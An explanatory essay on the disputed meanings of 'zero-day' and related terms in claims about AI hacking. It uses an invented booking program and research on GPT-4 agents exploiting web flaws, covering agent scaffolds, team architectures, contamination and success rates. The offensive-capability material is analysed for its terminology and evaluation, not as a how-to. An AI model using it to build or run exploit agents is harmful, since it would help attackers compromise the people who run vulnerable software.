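# Disputed meanings of "zero-day", "autonomous" and "novel" in claims about AI hacking

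## Flaws, exploits and AI agents: what a reader needs to know

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can find security flaws in software and use them to break into computers. Academic researchers test this ability, and AI companies report on it when they release new models. Their accounts often describe the flaw as a "zero-day", the AI as working "autonomously" and the finding as "novel". Security practitioners used all three terms long before language models could hack, with meanings that were at least partly settled, and the newer uses do not always match the older ones. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how software flaws come to light and how researchers build and test AI systems that hack.

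### The life of a flaw

Hallbook is an invented program that village halls and sports clubs install on their own web servers to handle room bookings. A programmer adds a search box so that visitors can look up their past bookings. The new code pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. It works with ordinary names, and the small company that makes Hallbook releases the new version to two thousand customers. Nobody knows that the program now contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its makers did not intend.

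The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of such flaws, defines a vulnerability more strictly. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Hallbook search box is a new instance of a very familiar class of flaw, pasting a stranger's text into a database command. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, make the same distinction between class and instance using server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Practitioners had known about this class since at least 2011, and ten years later attackers used an instance of it in a major hack of Microsoft.

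Eight months after the search box appears, a security researcher notices that an odd search term makes the page malfunction. She installs her own copy of Hallbook and works out an input that returns every customer's bookings. That input is an exploit, which means input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Her exploit is a proof of concept because it only demonstrates, on a machine she owns, that the flaw is real. A criminal's exploit for the same flaw might quietly copy the whole database from someone else's server.

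She then reports the flaw to the company, and disclosure begins. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a guide to this stage with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, titled *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It recommends, roughly, that the company acknowledge the report within a few working days, judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix and let the researcher check it. Meanwhile, both sides keep quiet for an agreed period, the embargo. A longer embargo is not always safer, because somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime, and each additional person who knows about it could leak it.

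Around this time the flaw gets its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The maker of the product usually has the first chance to assign one, and under the CVE Program's rules it should do so whether or not a fix exists. If nobody ever makes the flaw public, the issuer must withdraw the number. A CVE shows only that an authorised organisation had reasonable evidence of a flaw in a product, not that the flaw is serious or that anyone has used it in an attack. If an issuer cannot decide a doubtful case, it should lean towards assigning a number. Two other rules affect CVE counts. A flaw in shared code gets a single number however many programs contain that code, and flaws deliberately planted for teaching or research get none.

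In January the company releases a patch, a change to the installed software that corrects the problem, along with a public notice describing it. Twelve hundred of the two thousand customers install it within a week. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists many of the reasons the others don't. An organisation may have to wait for a planned outage, want to test the patch first, or have more urgent patches to install. Some run versions so old that the vendor no longer supports them and will never patch them. If the company had included the correction in a release without mentioning it, which practitioners call a silent fix, even fewer customers would have installed it.

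The eight hundred stragglers are now in more danger. Souppaya and Scarfone explain that risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it. The search box flaw is now a one-day or n-day vulnerability, meaning that it has been disclosed but can still be used against systems without the patch. Three weeks later, somebody uses it to break into a tennis club's server. The flaw has now been exploited in the wild, meaning in a real attack rather than in a laboratory or test.

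If the burglar had found the flaw in the search box in the summer, before the researcher did, the tennis club would have had no patch to install, and the company would not have known it needed to write one. Practitioners call an attack in those circumstances a zero-day attack, though they disagree about whether the term depends on the vendor not knowing about the flaw, the public not knowing about it, or the lack of a fix.

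### Flaw types that recur

The Hallbook flaw allows SQL injection. Most programs use the language SQL to query their databases, and they should keep their own commands separate from the text that users supply. If a program fails to do this, the database can interpret a user's input as SQL instead of ordinary data, according to MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard list of flaw types. The user can then read records meant for others, and sometimes change or delete them.

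Cross-site scripting also begins with careless handling of input, but the victim is another visitor. Suppose Hallbook lets people attach comments to bookings and shows them to the hall's manager. If a comment contains a small program and Hallbook passes it along unaltered, the manager's browser will run it as if it were part of the site. The attack is dangerous, Reed writes in *CISA and FBI release secure by design alert on cross-site scripting*, because it exploits the trust that users place in a legitimate site. The planted script may be able to do whatever the manager could do while logged in.

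Memory-safety errors occur in a lower layer of software and have long affected browsers and operating systems. In older languages such as C, the programmer manages the computer's memory by hand, and a mistake can make the program read or write in the wrong place. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, issued with the FBI, covers the best-known case, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data outside the memory reserved for it. Another, use after free, occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released. These errors can crash the program, corrupt or leak data, or let an attacker run their own code on the machine. Getting from a crash to running code can take much more work, so readers can't tell from a report that an AI "found a memory bug" whether the bug can be used that way. Newer languages are designed to prevent these errors, but rewriting old programs in them is slow.

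How common a type of flaw is provides a poor guide to how much attackers use it. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and use after free seventh. But it also shows that the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited includes fourteen use-after-free flaws, seven cross-site scripting flaws and four SQL injection flaws.

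### Agents and scaffolds

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act and respond to the results, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The surrounding program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a web page. The program opens the page and sends back the contents, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done or the run reaches a limit.

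In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) describe a well-known early agent that they built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They gave it a web browser, a command line, web search, a file editor and a way to run code, and in the prompt they encouraged it to be creative and not give up. The agent came to 91 lines of code and took somewhat over twenty actions in an average attempt. The prompts, tools and control code that people build around a model make up its scaffold.

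Scaffolds can matter as much as models. Zhu and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Illinois, also used GPT-4 but arranged it as a team. A planning agent explored the website, a manager assigned the work, and six other agents carried it out, most of them specialists in one type of flaw. The researchers had picked five or six documents for each of these six agents to consult. The team succeeded 4.3 times as often per attempt as a single GPT-4 agent, with neither given a description of the flaw. When the researchers kept the specialists but sent them out at random, with no planner or manager, the success rate fell by a factor of 13. A claim that "GPT-4 can hack websites" is therefore always about GPT-4 in a particular scaffold, and some of the skill may belong to the people who built that scaffold.

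The word "exploit" can also cover different parts of the job, so two papers that use it may describe tasks of very different difficulty. Fang and colleagues normally gave their agent the CVE description, which identified the flaw, and the agent had to work out how to exploit it. When they withheld the description, the agent still identified the right flaw in five of fifteen cases but exploited only one of the five. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, define exploiting a vulnerability to include detecting it.

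### What the model had already seen

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, called its knowledge cutoff. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing systems. If the problems and their solutions were already on the web when the developer collected the data, the model may reproduce an answer it saw in training, and a high score then reflects memory rather than skill. Researchers call this contamination. Security flaws are especially prone to it because disclosure makes descriptions of them public, often along with working exploits.

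The usual remedy is to choose flaws that became public after the model's training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in December cannot have learned about the Hallbook search box from the notice published in January. All fourteen flaws in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark meet this rule. Fang and colleagues applied it less strictly, and eleven of their fifteen flaws became public after GPT-4's cutoff of 6 November 2023. Given descriptions of the flaws, their agent exploited nine of those eleven and all four of the older ones. With so few flaws, that difference is too small to show whether memory helped.

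A cutoff limits only what the model learned in training. An agent with a search tool can still look up a notice published yesterday, so a careful tester has to rule this out separately. Zhu and colleagues checked by hand that their agents did not search for the flaws. The cutoff also has no bearing on whether the vendor knows of a flaw or has fixed it.

### One success in five tries

An agent may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so researchers run several attempts and report the results in one of two ways. Pass at 1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, estimated as the share of all attempts that succeeded. Pass at 5 is the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of five attempts.

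Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of ten flaws. It exploits one flaw every time, another twice, two more once each, and the remaining six never. Its pass at 1 is 18%, because nine of the fifty attempts succeeded. Its pass at 5 on the same attempts is 40%, because it exploited four of the ten flaws at least once.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Zhu and colleagues reported success rates of 18% with one attempt and 42% with five. Fang and colleagues, whose agent was given descriptions of the flaws, reported 40% and 86.7%. If Zhu's agent had had an independent 18% chance of exploiting each flaw on every attempt, it would have exploited about 63% of them within five attempts (1 − 0.82⁵). The lower figure of 42% suggests that it could exploit some flaws fairly reliably and others hardly at all. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the choice between the two measures arises with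 any model.

Zhu and colleagues make pass at 5 their main measure because an attacker needs to get in only once. That is reasonable when failed attempts cost little, as they did in these tests. Fang and colleagues put the cost at $3.52 per attempt, or $8.80 per successful exploit. The measure is less convincing for an attack on a defended network, where four failures might alert someone before the fifth try. In both studies, the researchers checked by hand whether an exploit had worked. More than four in five individual attempts failed, so "42%" does not mean that the agent works nearly half the time.

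### A sound result under the wrong name

In a final hypothetical case, a research team installs an unpatched copy of Hallbook on an isolated test machine a month after the fix came out. They give an agent a login but no description of the flaw. The model's training data ends before the public notice of the flaw, and the agent cannot search the web. On the fourth of five attempts, it finds the search box and uses it to extract the bookings. The team reports that an AI has autonomously exploited a novel zero-day.

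The experiment may be sound. The flaw was real, the model had not seen it described, and nobody wrote the exploit for it. But a security practitioner who hears that sentence could picture an AI that picked its own target and broke in through a flaw the vendor didn't know about, which is not what happened. The team might answer that their paper defines each term and that the sentence is correct by those definitions. A reader of published claims about AI hacking therefore needs to check both whether the result holds up and whether it is the result that the words lead people to expect.

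## What "zero-day" means among security practitioners

In the Hallbook example, the company knows about the flaw for some time before it releases a patch. Until then, its customers don't know about the flaw and have no patch to install. Security practitioners could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw is a zero-day during that period, because the term has several established definitions and only some of them cover this case.

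### The main definitions

In *Before We Knew It*, a 2012 study from the security company Symantec, Bilge and Dumitras define zero-day attacks as those that exploit vulnerabilities which "have not been disclosed publicly". This definition includes flaws the vendor already knows about. It suited their aim of measuring how long attackers use a flaw before the public hears of it. They used data from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it, eWeek reported, and found attacks that began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Earlier researchers had estimated these periods from the creation dates of public proof-of-concept exploits, which are a poor guide to when real attacks began.

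*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study from the American research organisation RAND, gives two more definitions in a footnote. It describes zero-day vulnerabilities as those for which "no patch or fix has been publicly released", then says that "zero-day" refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. The two definitions usually cover the same flaws, but not while a vendor is working on a fix. If Hallbook's makers received the researcher's report forty days ago and still haven't released a patch, the flaw is a zero-day by the first definition but not by the second.

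Journalists who covered the study tended to use only half of the footnote. SC Media described zero-days as flaws with no public fix, while Defense Daily and Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* described them as flaws unknown to the vendor. RAND's best-known result doesn't depend on either definition. Its researchers studied more than 200 flaws and found an average life of 6.9 years, measured from the first private discovery to public disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras's figure of 312 days also runs to public disclosure, but it starts with an attack. The two studies also used different samples, so their figures are not estimates of the same thing.

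Some practitioners call a vulnerability a zero-day only if neither the vendor nor the public knows about it. Simon uses this definition in *Zero Day Attack*, a glossary from the security company Oligo, and explains that the "zero" is the number of days the vendor has had to respond.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a vulnerability "maliciously exploited in the wild before a patch was made publicly available". It counted 90 of them in 2025, up from 78 in 2024, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). The count excludes flaws that researchers find and vendors fix before anyone exploits them. A flaw that meets the definition keeps the label permanently, even after it is patched. If attackers exploit a flaw in March and the vendor patches it in April, it is still one of the year's zero-days in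 December, but under the other definitions it stops being one no later than April.

News coverage can easily lose this difference. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) covers the same 90 flaws but defines a zero-day as "a previously unknown software vulnerability". Google's definition would also include a flaw that the vendor had known about for months but not yet patched.

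Two flaws in WordPress, the website-building software, show how the definitions can differ. The security company Searchlight Cyber discovered them with the help of an OpenAI model, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026). WordPress released a patch on 17 July 2026, and Searchlight Cyber dates the first reports of mass attacks to 19 July. Before the patch, the flaws were undisclosed and had no public fix, so someone could fairly have called them zero-days. They don't belong in Google's count unless evidence emerges of an attack before the patch.

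### Who must be unaware, and until when

Each definition combines a condition about who knows of the flaw, or has used it, with an event that ends its zero-day status. The table compares the definitions by who knows of the flaw. "Defender" means an organisation that runs the software, such as the tennis club with its copy of Hallbook. "May know" means that the definition applies whether or not that party knows of the flaw.

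| Definition of a zero-day | Vendor | Public | Defender | Attacker | AI model | What ends the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed flaw used in an attack | may know | must not know | may know privately | must be using it | may know | public disclosure |
| Vendor has known for zero days | must not know | may know | may know | may know | may know | the vendor learns of it |
| Unknown to vendor and public | must not know | must not know | may know privately | may know | may know | either learns of it |
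| No public fix | may know | may know | may know | may know | may know | a public fix |
| Attacked before a public fix | may know | may know | may know | must have used it | may know | nothing |

In practice, a vendor rarely stays unaware of a flaw for long once the public knows about it. None of the definitions refers to defenders, although zero-days are alarming because defenders have no patch to install. None refers to AI models either, though researchers at the University of Illinois used "zero-day" for flaws newer than a model's training data.

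The definitions agree about the clearest cases. A flaw is a zero-day if attackers are using it while neither the vendor nor the public knows about it and no fix exists. If attacks on a flaw begin only after the vendor has announced and fixed it, they are not zero-day attacks, even if few customers have installed the patch. The break-in at the tennis club, three weeks after Hallbook's patch came out, therefore doesn't qualify. Practitioners disagree about the period in between, when some people know about the flaw and others don't, or when people know but have no fix.

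The disagreement has practical causes. Counting the days a vendor has known about a flaw fits the name best, but outsiders often can't find out when the vendor learned of it, and disclosure dates are easier to check. Defenders care most about whether a fix exists, but if the lack of one were enough to make a flaw a zero-day, a famous flaw in an abandoned product would remain one forever. Google's rule produces a list of documented attacks but leaves out any that nobody detected. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret is concerned with whether anyone else knows about it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's set of slides on the RAND study, lists this among the common questions.

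### Vulnerabilities, exploits and attacks

"Zero-day" can refer to a flaw, the code that exploits it, or an attack that uses the code. Simon notes that people use even the longer phrase "zero day attack" for all three. A zero-day vulnerability may exist without an exploit, and a researcher may write a zero-day exploit that nobody uses in an attack.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, identified an attacker using a "zero-day exploit" that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned a wide-scale attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented by discovering the exploit first. The term is reasonable for working code that targets an unpatched flaw. But if the attack never happened, the flaw would not qualify for the annual count by Google's own analysts, which includes only flaws maliciously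 exploited in the wild.

### One-days and n-days

The n in "n-day" is the number of days since a flaw became public, but "one-day" is seldom meant literally. Some of the "one-day" flaws that Fang and colleagues tested in 2024 had been public for months.

Practitioners differ on whether a flaw stops being a zero-day once it is disclosed or only once a fix exists. Suppose the researcher who found the Hallbook flaw had published it in December, a month before the patch, and a burglar had used it over Christmas. Practitioners who go by disclosure would call that an n-day attack, while those who go by the lack of a fix would call it a zero-day attack. The difference doesn't matter when a vendor publishes the notice and the patch together, as Hallbook's makers did.

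The same flaw can be used in both zero-day and n-day attacks. MacDonald, in *Field Notes*, describes activity around a 2026 flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting. Quiet probing began on 11 April, seventeen days before the vendor disclosed the flaw, and activity surged after the disclosure. Under the disclosure definition, any successful attack in the quiet period was a zero-day attack, and one a week after disclosure was an n-day attack, even if the attacker ran identical code. A reader could not tell which had happened from a report that hackers "exploited CVE-2026-41940".

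### Cases that strain the definitions

The flaw in the Hallbook search box existed for eight months before anybody noticed it. Several of the definitions, read literally, make it a zero-day from the day of release, since neither the vendor nor the public knew about it and no fix existed. Researchers who count zero-days don't normally go that far. RAND starts counting when somebody privately discovers the flaw, and Google counts a flaw only if an attacker has used it. Under the literal reading, though, "found a zero-day" may mean only "found a flaw that nobody had reported".

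The definitions differ more sharply for a flaw that the vendor knows about but has not fixed. Zero Day Initiative's notice *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that could let an attacker run code on a user's machine if the user opened a malicious file or page. OpenAI received the report on 2 June 2026, and the public notice appeared 100 days later, on 10 September. The flaw stopped being a zero-day in June under a definition based on the vendor's knowledge, but one based on public disclosure would have allowed the term until September.

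Flaws in unreleased code are even harder to classify. Suppose an outsider reads a draft of Hallbook's next version, spots a flaw, and the programmer corrects it before release. The vendor has known about the flaw for zero days when the report arrives, and the flaw is not public. But no village hall is running the draft, so an attacker has no ordinary customers to target and the company has no patch to send out. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in unreleased code for the database program SQLite. Calling such a flaw a zero-day is defensible under some definitions, but the term usually brings to mind an exposed defender, which these cases lack.

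### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. One of them, CVE-2026-109618, occurs when PHP runs out of memory at the wrong moment. Its history includes most of the situations in which the definitions of "zero-day" conflict.

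According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of this problem in 2024 while fixing something else. The maintainers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it but found no concrete way. They struggled to choose between several draft fixes, which all had serious drawbacks, and the work stalled more than once. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to run code on a server through the same underlying problem. OpenAI independently reported that problem the same day. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, writes that the audit used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice.

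The maintainers then prepared a fix in secret, but on 20 October somebody posted the two CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News and claimed that the flaws let attackers take over servers running versions as old as PHP 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). PHP's security team evidently did not yet regard the details as public, because it reserved the right to release the patch sooner if they became public. The patch came out the next day.

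| Stage of CVE-2026-109618 | Vendor unaware? | Undisclosed? | No public fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first signs in 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| From then until 10 August 2026 | disputable | yes | yes |
| 11 August until the leak on 20 October | no | yes | yes |
| From the leak until the fix on 21 October | no | partly | yes |
| After the fix | no | no | no |

The entry is disputable because the word "known" is ambiguous. Ferreira (2026) describes the bug as known in the headline, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 that "couldn't be exploited", so they went unfixed. In the Foundation's own account, which falls between these two, its developers knew of a defect and suspected a danger but had no working attack. The vendor's count of days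 began in 2024 if knowing about the defect is enough, or on 11 August 2026 if the vendor must know that someone can exploit it.

A CVE number does not show whether a flaw is still a zero-day either. PHP's maintainers reserved both numbers on 12 October, according to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), nine days before the public record and the fix. Whittaker describes a plan to get patches to the biggest web hosts before the public release, so a hosting company could have protected its servers while the flaw was still a zero-day for everyone else.

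Whether PHP2Shell meets Google's definition depends on a single event. On 17 October, four days before the fix, one of Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) logged an attempt to use the flaws. Riley reports that nobody knows whether the attempt would have worked on a real system, or how the attacker learned of the flaws. This evidence is enough to put PHP2Shell on Google's list if an attempt on a decoy counts as malicious exploitation in the wild, but not if the definition requires that a real server was compromised. GreyNoise first saw an attack succeed against one of its own decoys on 28 October. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the same day that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. Any of those break-ins that happened after the fix on 21 October were n-day attacks.

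According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's position was that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with that, since Calif's report reached the maintainers more than nine weeks before the attempt Amazon recorded. But a PHP developer had noticed the memory problem two years before either event.

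## "Zero-day" used for flaws newer than a model's training data

In June 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois used "zero-day" to mean a flaw that an AI model did not know about. Their paper *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* reported tests on flaws that were all already public but newer than GPT-4's training data. The group's previous paper dealt with one-days, which helps explain the choice of word.

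### The April paper on one-days

Fang and colleagues define a one-day as a vulnerability that is public but still unpatched on some system, a definition practitioners would recognise. Fourteen of the fifteen flaws in their test had CVE numbers. The other was ACIDRain, an attack on the databases behind online shops, which two academics described in 2017. The researchers reproduced all fifteen on isolated machines and tried ten language models on them, using the same kind of agent each time.

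GPT-4 exploited thirteen of the fifteen flaws, or 87%, within five attempts. The other nine models exploited none. ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source scanners that professionals use, also exploited none, although some of the flaws were in software that these scanners can't examine. In one of GPT-4's two failures, the agent could not navigate a website's menus. In the other, the flaw's detailed description was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

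GPT-4 had the CVE description in all of these runs, and without it the success rate fell to 7%. The researchers concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, and suggested that adding a planner and helper agents might make it better at finding them.

### Rohlf's objection

The agent's tools included web search. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, argued that this undermined the paper's conclusion. He looked for public exploits and found them for eleven of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to each of them. An agent that knew which flaw it was after could therefore have found a working exploit in a single search and copied it. (Eleven is also the number of flaws that became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, but these need not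 be the same eleven.)

Rohlf proposed a better test, giving GPT-4 the CVE description but no internet access. When he tried this on one flaw, GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. He concluded that the paper had demonstrated an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that combined existing material. He considered that a legitimate use of GPT-4, but not evidence that it could write its own exploits.

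Rohlf's evidence shows only that the agent could have copied exploits. Outsiders could not check whether it did, because the researchers left their prompts out of the published paper at OpenAI's request and did not release the agent's code or output. If eleven flaws had public exploits and the agent succeeded on thirteen, at least two of its successes were on flaws for which Rohlf had found no public exploit. This only weakly answers his objection, since one of the two may be ACIDRain, which the 2017 paper explained at length.

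The drop from 87% to 7% doesn't settle the matter either. Rohlf would expect an agent without a description to fail because it doesn't know what to search for, and the researchers would expect the same because they think finding a flaw is the hard part. Only a run across all fifteen flaws, with descriptions but without web search, could have distinguished between the two explanations.

### From "no description" to "zero-day"

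The runs without descriptions were a side experiment in April, but in June the group called that condition the "zero-day exploit setting" and presented a new system designed for it. Zhu and colleagues (as credited in the later revision) started from a weakness they had seen in the single agent, which would list several possible kinds of attack, choose one, and keep trying variations of it without returning to the others.

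They therefore divided the work among a planner, a manager and six other agents. The planner decides which pages and kinds of flaw look promising, and the manager chooses an agent for each job. Four of the six each specialise in one type of flaw, such as SQL injection or cross-site scripting, a fifth operates the ZAP scanner, and the sixth is a generalist. When a specialist finishes, the manager can use its findings to send it back with more detailed instructions or to brief a different agent. If a specialist reaches a dead end, the agents above it decide what to try next.

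The first version of the paper reported that this team exploited 53% of fifteen flaws within five attempts and 33.3% on a single attempt, although its tables list only fourteen flaws. Zhu and colleagues kept the title in the revision, which appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, but changed the number of flaws to fourteen and the success rates to 42% and 18%. Dropping one flaw can't explain the whole change, because even if the team had exploited that flaw on all five attempts, removing it would have lowered the single-attempt rate only to about 29%.

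All fourteen flaws had CVE numbers, with publication dates between 1 February and 15 May 2024. The version of GPT-4 tested had training data up to December 2023. Four of the flaws had also appeared in the April paper, as part of a "benchmark of real-world one-day vulnerabilities". In June, the same four were included in a benchmark of zero-day vulnerabilities. They were still public, and the difference was that the agent no longer received a description of them.

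One of those four, a flaw in the ticket reservation system alf.io, shows how much a description can matter. The flaw reveals information to anyone who visits a particular address on the server. In April, the single agent had the description and succeeded. The later team didn't have it and failed, because nothing on the website mentions the address. Nearly all of the difficulty was in finding the flaw, since exploiting it, as Rohlf had remarked, seemed to require little more than requesting the right page.

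A successful exploit cost an average of $24.40 without a description of the flaw, compared with $8.80 in the April tests. Both figures cover only the AI model's fees and leave out the other costs of a real attack. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need an hour and a half to explore a website, at a cost of $75.

### Unknown to whom?

The paper contains two definitions of a zero-day. The abstract describes zero-days as vulnerabilities "unknown to the agent ahead of time". The background section describes them as "unknown to the deployer of the computer system" and adds that the terminology varies between sources. A deployer is an organisation that runs the software, like the tennis club with its copy of Hallbook.

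These definitions often lead to different answers. Each case in the table involves the search-box flaw that Hallbook announced and fixed in January, and an agent whose training data ends in December.

| Case | Established term | Unknown to the deployer? | Unknown to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the summer, a burglar finds the flaw, explains it to an agent and sends the agent to attack a club | zero-day | yes | no |
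| In February, a club has not seen the notice, and the agent gets no description | n-day | yes | yes |
| In February, a club has seen the notice but not installed the patch, and the agent gets no description | n-day | no | yes |
| In February, the same club faces an agent that has read the notice | n-day | no | no |

Classifying the four cases by what the deployer knows gives the established answer in three of them, but going by what the agent knows gives it in only one. The summer burglary is the most awkward case for the abstract's definition. It is a zero-day attack on a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about, but the definition excludes it because the burglar has told the agent about the flaw.

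Taken literally, the deployer definition doesn't fit the experiment, because the researchers deployed the vulnerable programs themselves and knew their flaws. They could reply that they were imitating a deployer who didn't know. But the background section also defines one-day vulnerabilities as those that are disclosed but unpatched, which describes all fourteen flaws as they stood on the test machines. By the paper's own background definitions, it is a study of one-days, and its title fits only the definition in the abstract.

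That definition helps guard against contamination. Zhu and colleagues chose flaws newer than the training data and made sure that the agents did not look them up, which removes the main basis for Rohlf's complaint about the April paper. These precautions make the result more trustworthy, but they concern what the model could have known in advance, a problem already called "contamination".

### A flaw outside the catalogue

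One run came closer to the established meaning, apparently by accident. The target was flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites that had two of the fourteen flaws. The agents had login details for it. The agent specializing in cross-site scripting made three attempts. On the first, it logged in, looked around and stopped after listing ideas. On the second, it planted a script in an ordinary post and published the post on the site's main page. On the third, it did so again and then found the catalogued flaw in the photo gallery.

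Zhu and colleagues note in a parenthesis that the script in the post exploited a vulnerability other than the one in the CVE entry. If nobody had reported this second flaw, it was closer to a zero-day than anything in the benchmark. But it may not have been a flaw, since some website-management programs deliberately let administrators put scripts in posts, or somebody else may have already reported it under another number. To find out, the researchers would have had to search existing reports and ask the maintainers.

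SecurityWeek described a similar event more clearly in September 2026. OpenAI had tested its model GPT-6 Astra on recently disclosed flaws, and SecurityWeek reported that the model also uncovered two zero-days during the test. The article used different terms for the flaws the testers had chosen and those the model came across by itself.

### Does the title mislead?

Schneier (2024) brought the follow-up to a wide audience of security practitioners in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, a post on his blog. He wrote that the agents were exploiting zero-days, "which means they are not trained on them", rather than finding new vulnerabilities. Within two hours, a commenter signing as SHL objected that a zero-day is an unpublished vulnerability that somebody has discovered but that the vendor and the wider public don't know about. SHL later added that information security professionals recognise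 only this original meaning.

The practitioners' argument can be set out in steps.

1. "Zero-day" has a settled meaning among security practitioners.
2. People who read a title about hacking will assume that meaning.
3. The flaws in the experiment don't fit it.
4. The title therefore misleads them.

Other commenters disputed that the meaning is settled. Clive Robinson, a regular on the blog, quoted Bilge and Dumitras's definition, which depends on public disclosure, and Wikipedia's, which allows for a definition based on the lack of a fix. He concluded that neither industry nor academia had reached a consensus. Another commenter, PHP, held that a flaw remains a zero-day until a patch is available. A third argued that the meaning had never changed and quoted RAND's definition, which is based on how long the vendor has known about the flaw. That definition somewhat supports Robinson's conclusion,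 because it differs from the ones he quoted.

Robinson was right that practitioners disagree about what "zero-day" means. But the argument against calling these flaws zero-days holds without a settled definition if they fall outside every meaning in common use, and they nearly do. They were public, so they don't meet any definition that requires secrecy, and the vendors very likely knew about them by then. Google's definition requires an attack in the wild before a patch came out, and the researchers did not select flaws on that basis.

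One or two of the fourteen flaws might be zero-days under the definition based on the lack of a fix. The paper lists each flaw's CVE number, publication date and severity, but not whether the vendor had released a patch, and makers of small open-source programs sometimes never release one. But those flaws would qualify for a reason unrelated to GPT-4's training data, and one or two could not justify the label for the whole set.

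The established definitions of "zero-day" differ, but they all describe how far the world has got in responding to a flaw. Using the term for flaws newer than a model's training data fits none of them, because it depends on the model's training cutoff instead. The same flaw could be a "zero-day" for an older model and not for its successor.

The second reply was that the authors had defined their term. A commenter called Winter pointed to the definition in the abstract and told SHL that anyone discussing the study should use the study's terms. This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, because scientists often give ordinary words special senses and careful readers of the abstract had no reason to think the authors were hiding theirs. It is less convincing as an answer to the charge that the title misleads, because titles circulate without their abstracts. Readers who reached the background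 section would also have found a different definition there.

The best defence of the word may be that the experiment simulates a zero-day attack, though neither commenter said so. An agent without a description faces the same task whether or not other people know about the flaw. It has to explore a program, notice that something is wrong and work out how to exploit it. Researchers can't easily build a benchmark from real zero-days, because they need to know where the flaws are to check the results, and once they know, they ought to report them. Recently published flaws with the descriptions removed are a sensible substitute.

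The simulation is still imperfect. Every program in the benchmark contained at least one flaw that a person had already found and the researchers could reproduce. An attacker looking for a real zero-day has no such guarantee and may spend weeks on a program without finding anything. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing open-source web software may have made their sample unrepresentative. A phrase such as "simulated zero-day setting" would have described both the purpose of the test and its limits.

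### How the word travelled

Later accounts of the paper provide some evidence on whether readers will assume the established meaning of "zero-day". Schneier repeated the paper's definition accurately but presented it as the term's general meaning. Robinson's first comment on the post shows why the two meanings are easy to confuse. He reasoned that a real zero-day is unknown, so it can't be in the model's training data. That is roughly correct, but a flaw missing from the training data isn't necessarily a zero-day, because it may have been published the month after the data ends.

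IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) says in its opening paragraph that GPT-4 can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, and later refers to "real zero-day vulnerabilities". It also explains that the flaws in the test set became known after the training cutoff, so an attentive reader could have worked out what "zero-day" meant here, though not from the headline alone.

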